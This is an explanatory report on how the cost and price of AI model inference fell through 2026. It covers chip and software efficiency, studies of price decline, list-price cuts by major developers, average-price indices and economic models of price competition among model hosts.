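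### Using fewer tokens for a task

The cost of a task is the cost of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. For a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and managed long contexts, but not the model itself. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, combines both kinds of saving. Anthropic said the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", but not how much less (quoted in Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its estimate that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run refers to customers' bills and reflects both lower prices and fewer tokens per task. Anthropic's own costs may have fallen by more or less than 40%.

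### How the gains multiply

Savings multiply when they affect different parts of the cost formula. The table starts with an assumed cost of $2.00 to generate a million tokens on a GB200 chip, then applies three measured gains. The gains come from tests on different models, so the result is only illustrative.

| Step | Chip cost per hour | Million output tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
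| GB200 with 2025 software | $1.84 | 0.92 | $2.00 |
| Same chip with July 2026 software | $1.84 | 1.53 | $1.20 |
| Rubin chip | $3.57 | 8.9 | $0.40 |
| Model with a quarter of the active parameters | $3.57 | 35.7 | $0.10 |

The software and chip gains come from Ibarra and colleagues, at 200 tokens a second per user. A year of better software cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7, and Rubin cut it by a further factor of three. The last row uses V4.1-Flash's advantage over V4 Pro and assumes that output rises in proportion. This is the best case, because reading stored conversations and moving data between chips also take time. In total, the cost falls by a factor of 20.

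At lower speeds, the software and chip gains together are only a little over twofold. If the smaller model then doubled output instead of quadrupling it, the total gain would be slightly more than fourfold.

Drafting and four-bit numbers do not appear in the table because CoreWeave used both on the old and the new chips. Multiplying by another three to five for drafting would count the same gain twice. The methods can also interfere with each other. Hosts have to split Kimi K3 across several B200 servers, and until shortly before August 2026 vLLM could not combine drafting with one common way of splitting a model, so the B200 performed very badly on Kimi K3.

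The choice of model can greatly affect the cost of inference. In SemiAnalysis' autumn comparison, V4.1-Flash cost between a twentieth and a sixtieth as much to run as the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.3 on the same B300 chips at the same speed. The range is wide because SemiAnalysis rounds the figure for V4.1-Flash to the nearest tenth of a cent.

### How fast the methods spread

DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash and its design. On the day of the release, LMSYS (2026), the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang, explained how to run the model, as it had done for V4 in April. By October, *Context Compaction for World Models* had analysed the new design in general terms that other developers could apply. DeepSeek had based the design on YOCO, which other researchers published in 2024. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a memory-saving method from MIT and Nvidia.

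Improvements to serving software spread in the same way. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements that engineers preparing for the AgentX benchmark contributed to eight serving programs, most of them open-source. Any host that uses these programs can install the improvements without having to develop them.

The influence of staff moves is harder to trace. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip programme, previously worked on Google's AI chips, and Shan and colleagues note that the part of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip that multiplies numbers resembles Google's design. But OpenAI could also have learned that design from published papers.

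A cost lead can last longer when the method behind it takes longer to copy. A host can install better software in a day. A developer that wants V4.1-Flash's shorter path for prompts has to train a new model, so DeepSeek's lead can last until its competitors' next releases. A custom chip takes longer still. OpenAI needed about 16 months from hiring its first chip engineers to sending the design to the factory, and will need more than another year to reach volume production. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta and Microsoft started earlier, but their chips have not succeeded.

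Some hosts run the same published model more efficiently than others. DeepSeek offers help to companies planning to run V4.1-Flash on 2,000 chips with a separate storage cluster. A small host cannot afford such a system, so it may not get the full saving even with the same model files.

### What slows the fall

Newer chips cost more per hour, which offsets part of their gain in output. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin produced almost six times as many tokens as the GB200, but its higher hourly cost meant that its cost per token was a third of the GB200's. At up to 100 tokens a second, it produced about three times as many, and the same increase in hourly cost left its cost per token at about two-thirds of the GB200's. If demand for chips stays high, their makers can keep charging more for each generation.

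Rubin's advantage depends on memory that is 2.8 times as fast as the GB300's, but Wccftech reports that the AI industry's demand has caused a shortage of such memory. The shortage makes new hardware more expensive, but it also makes designs such as V4.1-Flash more valuable because they need less memory per user.

Larger models offset some of the savings. Kimi K3 activates about twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's largest models are in the same size range as K3. Large models can also make older chips less useful before they wear out. An owner that has to replace chips sooner spreads the price of each chip over fewer tokens.

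Gartner's March 2026 forecast accounts for some of these limits. Gartner expects inference costs to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, or about 37% a year. It forecast costs separately for the newest chips and for the mix of chips it expects companies to have, and costs are considerably higher with the mix. It also expects agents to use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, and total spending on inference to rise.

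Gartner's forecast is cautious compared with the 2026 tests, in which one new generation of chips and a year of software work cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 at 200 tokens a second by 80%. But most companies will take years to replace their older chips, so average costs will fall more slowly than in the best tests. Gartner also assumes a fixed model size. If customers can switch to a smaller model that does the same work, as DeepSeek intends with V4.1-Flash, the cost of a given task can fall faster than Gartner forecasts.

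## What has happened to prices

The cost of reaching a fixed score on a hard test fell five- to tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the average price customers paid per token roughly halved between the spring and autumn of 2026. But the most capable models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, the same as in June. These findings are consistent because they concern different prices.

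### Four ways to measure the price

The price at constant capability is the lowest price of any model that reaches a fixed score on a fixed test. The list price of the newest frontier model is the price a developer publishes for its best product. The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, so it depends on which models customers choose. The cost per finished task also depends on how many tokens the task takes and how often the model has to retry.

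The four measures can move in different directions at once. Suppose every customer uses the best model, which costs $10 per million tokens, and a task takes a million tokens. A year later, a small model as good as the old one costs $1, a new, better model costs $10, and customers split their tokens equally between the two. The price at constant capability has fallen by 90%, the list price of the best model has not changed, and the average price paid has fallen by 45%, to $5.50. If the new model reasons at length and uses three million tokens per task, the cost of a task done with the best model has risen from $10 to $30.

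### Price at constant capability

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of matching a given score had fallen on six tests. For each test, it took the score of a well-known model, listed the models that later matched it at a lower price, and fitted a trend line that falls by the same factor every year. Prices are averages that count input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens. The yearly fall ranged from 9-fold, for matching GPT-3.5 at writing short programs, to 900-fold.

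One of the series follows GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

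The trend line for this series falls 40-fold a year, but the price fell about 27-fold a year from the first row to the last. Nearly all of that fall came in the first 14 months. The bar was also low, since GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly and guessing among the four options would get 25%.

The estimate of a 900-fold annual fall in price is even weaker. It measures the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions, and Epoch AI's data for it come from four models released within seven months. The last of them, Phi 4, cost an eighteenth as much as the third. Without Phi 4, the same calculation gives a fall of about 30-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last. Its data end in February 2025, so they cover only the market's early years.

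Epoch AI compared prices per token, which misses a change that began in late 2024. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they can charge less per token and still cost more per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by estimating the cost of running a whole test. They took the lowest price on offer for each model between April 2024 and October 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. For each test, they then fitted the equation

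log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The score enters as ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)), where Y is the share of correct answers, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ measures how cost changes over time between models of equal score. If time is in years and β₂ is −2, the cost falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year on GPQA Diamond and on competition mathematics problems. These rates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included every model, the fall was almost half as large. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software faults, they had 21 prices from 19 models, and the margin of error included no fall at all. They also left out price increases, which they attributed mostly to cheap hosts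 dropping old models. Leaving these out would, if anything, make the fall look faster.

The cost of reaching a given GPQA score fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. This is probably because a new high score is expensive while only one or two models can reach it, whereas dozens of hosts already compete to sell access to models that reach the lower scores.

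Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a much slower decline. Du collected 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted the models into three classes by input price: economy models at under $0.50 per million tokens, mid-tier models up to $5, and flagships above that. For each class, Du fitted the curve

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

where P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time a price takes to halve, is ln 2 ÷ λ. It came to 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for the mid-tier and 3.59 years for flagships.

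The curves fit badly. Time accounts for 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and 3% in flagship prices, so the flagship half-life means very little. The classes also overlap, because Du counts GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship but also uses it as the starting point of the mid-tier's decline.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on one of six tests | 2021 to February 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
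| Gundlach and colleagues | Score, counting the tokens used | April 2024 to October 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Du, economy models | Price class | 2020 to March 2026 | 1.9 times |
| Du, mid-tier models | Price class | 2020 to March 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Du, flagships | Price class | 2020 to March 2026 | 1.2 times |

Du's results differ from the others mostly because each held different things fixed. Economy models are far more capable in 2026 than they were in 2023, and Du's half-lives don't account for that improvement. A model whose price drops from $6 to $0.30 also changes class, so the largest falls don't appear within any one class. Du's headline comparison is across classes, from GPT-3 at $60 in 2020 to the much better Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 in 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year.

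Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they left out the market's first years, and they had almost ten times as many models per test.

Few customers saw prices fall as fast as either study suggests, because both follow the cheapest seller. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, and found that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed models of the same ability. A customer who stayed with a closed model therefore paid about ten times the price that a constant-capability study would record.

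### List prices of the best models

The best model's list price has moved up and down without a clear trend. By Epoch AI's weighted average of input and output prices, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus cost $30 a year later. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 that June. The leading models of September 2026 cost $20 ($10 for input and $50 for output), more than three times the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

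Du attributes the uneven path of flagship prices to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models in the four quarters Du compared. They cost 83 times as much as other models in the third quarter of 2024 but half as much in the first quarter of 2025, when DeepSeek launched its R1 model at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1.

### The price cuts of June to September 2026

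American list prices for models below the top tier dropped sharply over the summer of 2026. According to Woolf's timeline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June at $5 per million input tokens, $30 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cache-read tokens. Anthropic followed on 24 July with Opus 5 at $5, $25 and $0.50.

The 80% cut to Luna followed on 30 July. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. In August, Anthropic dropped its plan to raise Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 for input and $10 for output. OpenAI also reduced Sol to $4 and $20 for three months. Woolf calls this a cut of about 20%, which is right for input, but the output price fell by a third.

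On 22 September, both companies launched cheaper successors. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, and Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. Woolf found GPT-6 Sol disappointing, but a week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same input and output prices and halved the price of cache reads.

Most of these reductions came with a new model, while the price of the old one stayed the same. Customers had to switch models to benefit, which can mean testing their work again.

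Prices for the top models did not change. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens on 1 September, the same as Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at those prices two days later. Only Fable's cache reads became cheaper, falling from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens.

Yet the price of similar capability fell within weeks. Twenty-six days after Astra's launch, GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much per input or output token, and Woolf, a programmer who used both, judged them comparable. This is one person's opinion, not a test score. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon at prices starting at $3 per million input tokens.

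### A coding agent's bill

For an agent, the price of cache reads can matter more than the two prices that developers advertise. Take a coding agent that uses 100 million tokens: 96 million cache reads, 3 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens. At Fable 5's prices, the bill is

96 × $1 + 3 × $10 + 1 × $50 = $176

At Fable 5.1's prices, only the first term changes:

96 × $0.25 + 3 × $10 + 1 × $50 = $104

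The customer saves $72, or 41%, because the price cut of three-quarters applies only to cache reads, which are 55% of the bill. Woolf estimated that the same cut would save 70% to 75%, reasoning that cache reads are 96% to 99% of an agent's tokens. They are 96% of the tokens here too, but a much smaller share of the bill, because each output token costs as much as 50 cache reads.

Even at the top of Woolf's range, where 99% of tokens are cache reads, the customer saves only 62% if the rest divide between input and output as before, and 68% if the agent writes nothing. To save 70%, an agent with the original balance of input and output would need about 99.6% of its tokens to be cache reads.

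The next table applies the original bill to the other models in Woolf's timeline.

| Model and date of price | Input | Output | Cache read | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $93.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $70.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $35.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $25.60 |
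| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $18.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $3.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $1.76 |
| Opus 5, July | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $88.00 |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $51.20 |
| Fable 5, June | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $176.00 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $104.00 |
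| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $176.00 |

Woolf's other estimates are more accurate. He estimates a total reduction of 75% for the Sol family, and the bill fell by 72%. He estimates a saving of 40% to 60% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and the bill fell by 42%. The Luna bill fell by 91%.

### What a finished task costs

The bills above assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. The full calculation is

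cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success

The Sol bill fell from $93.00 to $25.60, but the saving would disappear if a newer model needed 3.6 times as many tokens for the same job. The number of tokens needed can also fall, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Erol and others (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, measured the cost of a correct answer directly. They found that it fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 problems but only 3.23-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

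Customers who always buy the best model may not be paying any less. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running each new model through a test, whatever its score. That cost had risen on GPQA Diamond and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified, where a single run cost thousands of dollars for some models. Larger models and longer reasoning had offset the savings from cheaper tokens.

Some sellers of low-priced models now advertise a price per task. Tencent said in November 2026 that its Hy4 Flash model could run an automated task for 0.038 yuan, about half a US cent. Such prices depend on which task the seller picks and whether failed attempts are counted.

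### What customers paid

The average price paid falls when developers cut prices, when customers move to cheaper models, and when more of the tokens are cache reads. It can differ greatly from the list price. Ramp, a provider of spending-management software, found that its customers paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although the model's list price was $5 for input and $30 for output. They paid $2.31 for the older GPT-4o, which had a much lower list price. Caching probably explains the difference, since businesses are more likely to run long agent sessions on the newer model.

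At Fable 5's prices, the agent's 100 million tokens cost an average of $1.76 per million. Without a cache, 99 million of them would be billed as new input, and the average would be $10.40 per million.

Caching can also make the average price misleading. If the same agent worked in longer sessions and read twice as much from the cache, its average price would fall 21%, from $1.76 to $1.39 per million tokens, but its total bill would rise 55%, from $176 to $272.

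YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) combines OpenRouter's traffic with that of large companies that buy models through cloud providers. The average price per token fell by 39% in the second half of 2025 but by only 6% from January to May 2026. By the end of March, OpenRouter's users were paying about 15% less than at the start of the year. The large companies paid about the same for each model as before and sent a growing share of their tokens to the expensive models.

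Vercel, which also passes requests on to many models, reports in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) that its customers paid almost 20% more per token in May than in April. The price held steady in June and fell by 13.6% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

Vercel calculated that the July price would have been the same as June's if customers had kept using the same mix of models. OpenAI's average price per token fell to 58% of its June level because 85% of its extra volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more per token. Vercel values every request at the list price, so its figures leave out any discounts that large customers negotiate.

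Vercel's monthly changes imply that the July price was still about 3% above April's. Its October index, which Woolf reproduces, put the price at 43.3% of April's level. All of the fall therefore came after July, while OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices and launching cheaper models.

Silicon Data, a company that tracks AI prices, publishes the LLM Token Expenditure Index, which measures the average price per million tokens, weighted by use. The index peaked at $2.07 in late May and fell below $1 in October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Despite its name, it does not measure total spending, which also depends on the number of tokens. Fortune (2026) cited it in June as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but it was the average price of a token that had doubled, because customers were buying more expensive models.

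Ramp's index covers only what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the average price at $0.68 per million tokens in September, 41% below its March peak. Roytburg reports that from 1 August, OpenAI's average fell 38% to $0.48 and Anthropic's fell 22% to $0.90. Over roughly the same weeks, frontier models' share of use dropped from about 53% to 45%, so some of the decline came from customers choosing cheaper models.

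| Index | Customers it covers | Period | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| YipitData | Large companies and OpenRouter users | July to December 2025 | −39% |
| YipitData | Large companies and OpenRouter users | January to May 2026 | −6% |
| Vercel | Users of its gateway | June to July 2026 | −13.6% |
| Silicon Data | Mixed | Late May to 22 October 2026 | −54% |
| Ramp | US businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic | March to September 2026 | −41% |
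| OpenRouter | Its paying users | January to mid-November 2026 | −83% |

The OpenRouter figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), and it is the largest partly because OpenRouter's users switch models readily. It excludes subscriptions and direct purchases from developers, so it is weak evidence about the large companies that YipitData found stay with expensive models.

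The choice of weights can determine whether a price index rises or falls. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) weights the list prices of the most popular models on OpenRouter by the money spent on each. On 22 October it was $5.11 per million tokens, up 8.9% in a week, while Silicon Data's index was falling. Dividing The Grid's estimate of daily spending, $32.0 million, by its count of 28.1 trillion tokens gives $1.14 per million. The first figure is higher because weighting by money gives expensive models most of the influence, while weighting by tokens gives it to cheap ones. The token-weighted figure is the right one to multiply by volume when estimating revenue.

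Prices were still falling in November 2026. Silicon Data's LLM spending index stood at $0.89 in the week to 3 November, down 7% from the week before and 57% from its peak, according to *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% from October to November.

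Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rental prices rose over the year as token prices fell. Cheaper rental therefore cannot explain the fall in token prices, which must come from serving more tokens per chip, from customers choosing cheaper models and reusing more cached text, or from sellers accepting a smaller margin.

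## When competition pushes price down to cost, and when it does not

Competition pushes price down to cost when sellers offer the same product, buyers can switch freely and every seller has spare capacity. The AI market in 2026 only partly met these conditions. Chinese developers cut some prices by half or more in early summer, when their models were close in ability. In August, DeepSeek raised its main price more than fourfold. Models that failed less often still sold for several times the price of rival models.

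### Bertrand's price war

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the extreme case in 1883. Two sellers make an identical product at the same cost per unit. Each can serve the whole market, and every buyer buys from whichever charges less.

Suppose two hosts sell access to Kimi K3, and each has the large owner's cost of $4.50 for a million input and a million output tokens. If both charge the list price of $18, they share the customers, and each earns $13.50 per sale. If one host drops its price to $17.90, it wins every customer and almost doubles its profit. The other now sells nothing, so it offers $17.80. Each host has the same reason to undercut the other at every price above $4.50. The price cuts stop at $4.50, because a lower price brings a loss on every sale and a higher one drives every customer away.

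Two sellers with equal costs are enough to remove all the profit, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. But if one host's cost is $4.50 per sale and the other's is $8, the price stops just under $8 and the lower-cost host keeps nearly $3.50 per sale. It keeps that profit until rivals copy the method behind its lower cost.

### Many hosts selling the same model

Open-weight models come closest to Bertrand's conditions, because any host can run the same files. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies serving models at the start of 2025 and 90 by the end, with more than 20 of them selling some of the same models.

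He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested whether these hosts sell the same product. They sent identical tasks to named hosts of six open-weight models and recorded price, accuracy, delay and availability. The table shows the price gap between the most expensive and cheapest hosts of each model, and the range of scores on multi-step mathematics.

| Model | Hosts tested | Dearest price ÷ cheapest | Accuracy in mathematics |
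|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 8.8 | 56–85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9–11 | 4.8–6.1 | 40–75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4–5 | 1.9–2.5 | 53–72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6–7 | 1.8–2.3 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 2.0 | 80–85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4 | 1.5 | 100% |

Bertrand's result predicts a ratio of 1 in every row. Llama 3.3 70B had the most hosts and one of the widest price spreads, so having more sellers was not enough to bring prices together.

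Differences in speed explain part of the spread in prices. More expensive hosts tended to answer faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and delay. Faster service also costs more to provide.

Accuracy had almost no correlation with price (0.05). In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the best one. In the median case, a buyer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest good one paid half the price of the most expensive one. Expensive hosts can keep customers who never run such tests or who fear that a cheap host serves a degraded copy of the model. The small tests behind the table probably exaggerate some of the differences in accuracy, but even in the larger tests, one host's copy of Llama 3.3 performed almost normally on general knowledge and failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

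Customers also respond slowly to price differences between hosts. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price for a model by 1% sells just over 1% more tokens of that model in the short run, whereas in Bertrand's market it would win every customer. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, so it misses customers who take weeks to switch, and the researchers could not fully rule out that demand also influenced prices.

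Some developers use licences to limit this competition. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a company with gross revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Amazon before it can sell access to the model. The large cloud companies therefore cannot undercut Amazon without its consent, though small hosts can.

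### What limited capacity does to price

The economist Francis Edgeworth objected in 1897 that a seller gains nothing from undercutting a rival if it has no room for the rival's customers. An invented market with two hosts illustrates this. Customers buy

billions of tokens a day = 120 − 10 × price in dollars per million tokens

The hosts already have their chips, and serving an extra million tokens costs each host $1. If each host can serve 110 billion tokens a day, they undercut each other until the price falls to $1 per million tokens, as in Bertrand's model.

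Now suppose each host can serve only 30 billion tokens a day. At $6, customers want 60 billion tokens, which is exactly what the two hosts can supply, and each host earns $150,000 a day. A host that charged less would earn less, because it is already full. A host that charged $7 would keep 20 billion tokens of demand and earn $120,000. Neither host gains by changing its price, so the price stays at six times the short-run marginal cost, even though the tokens are identical and customers can switch freely.

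When each host has room for 50 billion, the price never settles. If both charge $2, one can make more profit by raising its price to $4 and serving the customers its rival has no room for. The rival then raises its own price to just under $4, and the two undercut each other until the price reaches about $2.80, when one of them can make more profit by going back to $4. Edgeworth expected prices to keep moving up and down this way.

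David Kreps and José Scheinkman asked in 1983 how much capacity such sellers would build in the first place. In the example, let chips and buildings add $2 per million tokens, so that long-run marginal cost is $3. Each host then chooses to build 30 billion tokens a day and earns $90,000 after paying for the chips. If one built 35 billion, the price would drop to $5.50 and its profit to $87,500. Both hosts know that a price war will follow any surplus, so they avoid building one. If n equal hosts reason in this way, the price is

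price = 3 + 9 ÷ (n + 1)

This gives a price of $6 with two hosts, $3.82 with ten and $3.33 with 26, the number of hosts that sold K3 in October 2026. More competition therefore lowers the price toward the full cost of a token, including the chips, but never down to the $1.

The result depends on which customers get the cheap tokens. The example assumes that the cheaper host serves those who value tokens most. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that under other plausible rules for who gets served, sellers build more capacity and the price ends up lower. Sellers can also misjudge demand and build too much, a possibility the model leaves out.

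### DeepSeek's price increase

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April 2026 at $3.48 per million output tokens, with a temporary 75% discount, and made the discounted price of $0.87 permanent in May, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026). Alongside the official version of the model in August, DeepSeek (2026) announced new rates starting August 16. Output now costs $3.96 per million tokens at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week.

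Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) described the price increase as a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. The 1,100% figure fits the increase for cache reads, which went from about 0.37 cents to 4.4 cents per million tokens at peak. The peak price of output is only 14% above the April list price, and the peak price of new input, $1.32, is below April's $1.74. Most of the increase therefore reversed the earlier discount.

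The next table applies these prices to the coding agent that uses 96 million cache reads, 3 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

| Model and date of price | Cache read | Input | Output | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, early summer | $0.0037 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $2.53 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak from 16 August | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $6.07 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak from 16 August | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $12.14 |
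| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $3.72 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $52.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September | $0.20 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $51.20 |

The agent's bill rose almost fivefold at peak hours. OpenAI's small model cost the agent more than V4-Pro before DeepSeek raised its price, but now costs less at any hour.

DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", as quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The request limits in its price list, *Models & Pricing*, also point to a shortage. Customers may run 500 requests at a time on V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 on the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek was also adding capacity quickly. 张's *DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of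 2026, against 1.2 billion in all of 2025.

The new version of V4-Pro was also better at agent work, so quality may explain some of the increase. But quality cannot explain why peak prices are twice off-peak prices, because customers get the same model from the same seller at both times. Peak prices are higher because demand is higher while the number of chips is fixed.

V4-Pro's files are public, so other hosts could have undercut DeepSeek, but at least one, Doubleword, did not. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists output at $3.96 for immediate answers and $1.98 for work it may finish within a day, the same two prices as DeepSeek's. Doubleword specialises in large, slow batches and warns that it has little capacity for immediate requests, so it would gain little from cutting their price.

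Doubleword charges $0.18 per million output tokens for the first V4-Flash, less than DeepSeek's launch price of $0.28. But the coding agent costs more to run on Doubleword, $2.37 instead of $0.97, because cache reads cost $0.02 per million tokens there and $0.0028 at DeepSeek. DeepSeek can probably store conversations more cheaply than a small host can. When two hosts have different costs, the one with lower costs can keep a margin even on a model that it gives away.

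### Chinese discounts and American price cuts

The weeks before DeepSeek's increase looked much more like Bertrand's price war. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, describes a series of price cuts in China in May and June. The phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99%, and Tencent cut one of its models by nearly 70%. MiniMax halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba did the same for its newest model during a sales festival. Analysts at Bank of America said the competing Chinese models differed only slightly in ability.

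Some of these prices were meant to win customers and may not have reflected costs. DeepSeek's discount lasted less than four months. Chinese developers also charge very different prices. Zhipu AI charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Moonshot charges $15 for Kimi K3, more than Anthropic charges for Sonnet 5. K3's cache reads also cost more than Opus 5.5's, so the coding agent costs slightly more to run on K3 than on Opus 5.5.

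*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) links the American price cuts of July and August to these competitors. OpenAI's announcement offers some support for this. It included a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf notes that GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to V4-Pro on that chart without its 80% price cut. OpenAI was responding to a discounted price that DeepSeek withdrew about two weeks later.

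Chinese competition cannot be the only cause of the price cuts. Woolf interprets them as OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other, and Opus 5.5 was also cheaper to run than its predecessor. Prices fell only where substitutes existed. Anthropic did not lower the input or output price of its best model, Fable, which still led several rankings in August, according to Liu. OpenAI did cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time, four weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 5 at a similar price.

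### The cost of switching

In 1987 Paul Klemperer analysed markets in which buyers pay to change supplier. A seller in such a market can charge its existing customers more than a rival does, by as much as it costs them to switch. It also has a reason to sell cheaply at first, because it can later charge more to the customers it wins.

Switching AI models takes almost no technical work, as Kirk pointed out. DeepSeek accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a customer's software needs hardly any changes. DeepSeek also advertises a one-click set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

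The larger cost of switching is testing whether the new model does the job. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on a model and would need $3,000 of staff time to test another. If it expects to keep the new model for six months, the test costs $500 a month, so a rival has to charge less than half the current price to win its business. Over the same six months, a company that spends $100,000 a month and needs $30,000 of testing would save money by switching to a model priced more than 5% lower. Switching costs therefore protect prices much more among small customers than among large ones, unless testing costs grow as fast as the bill.

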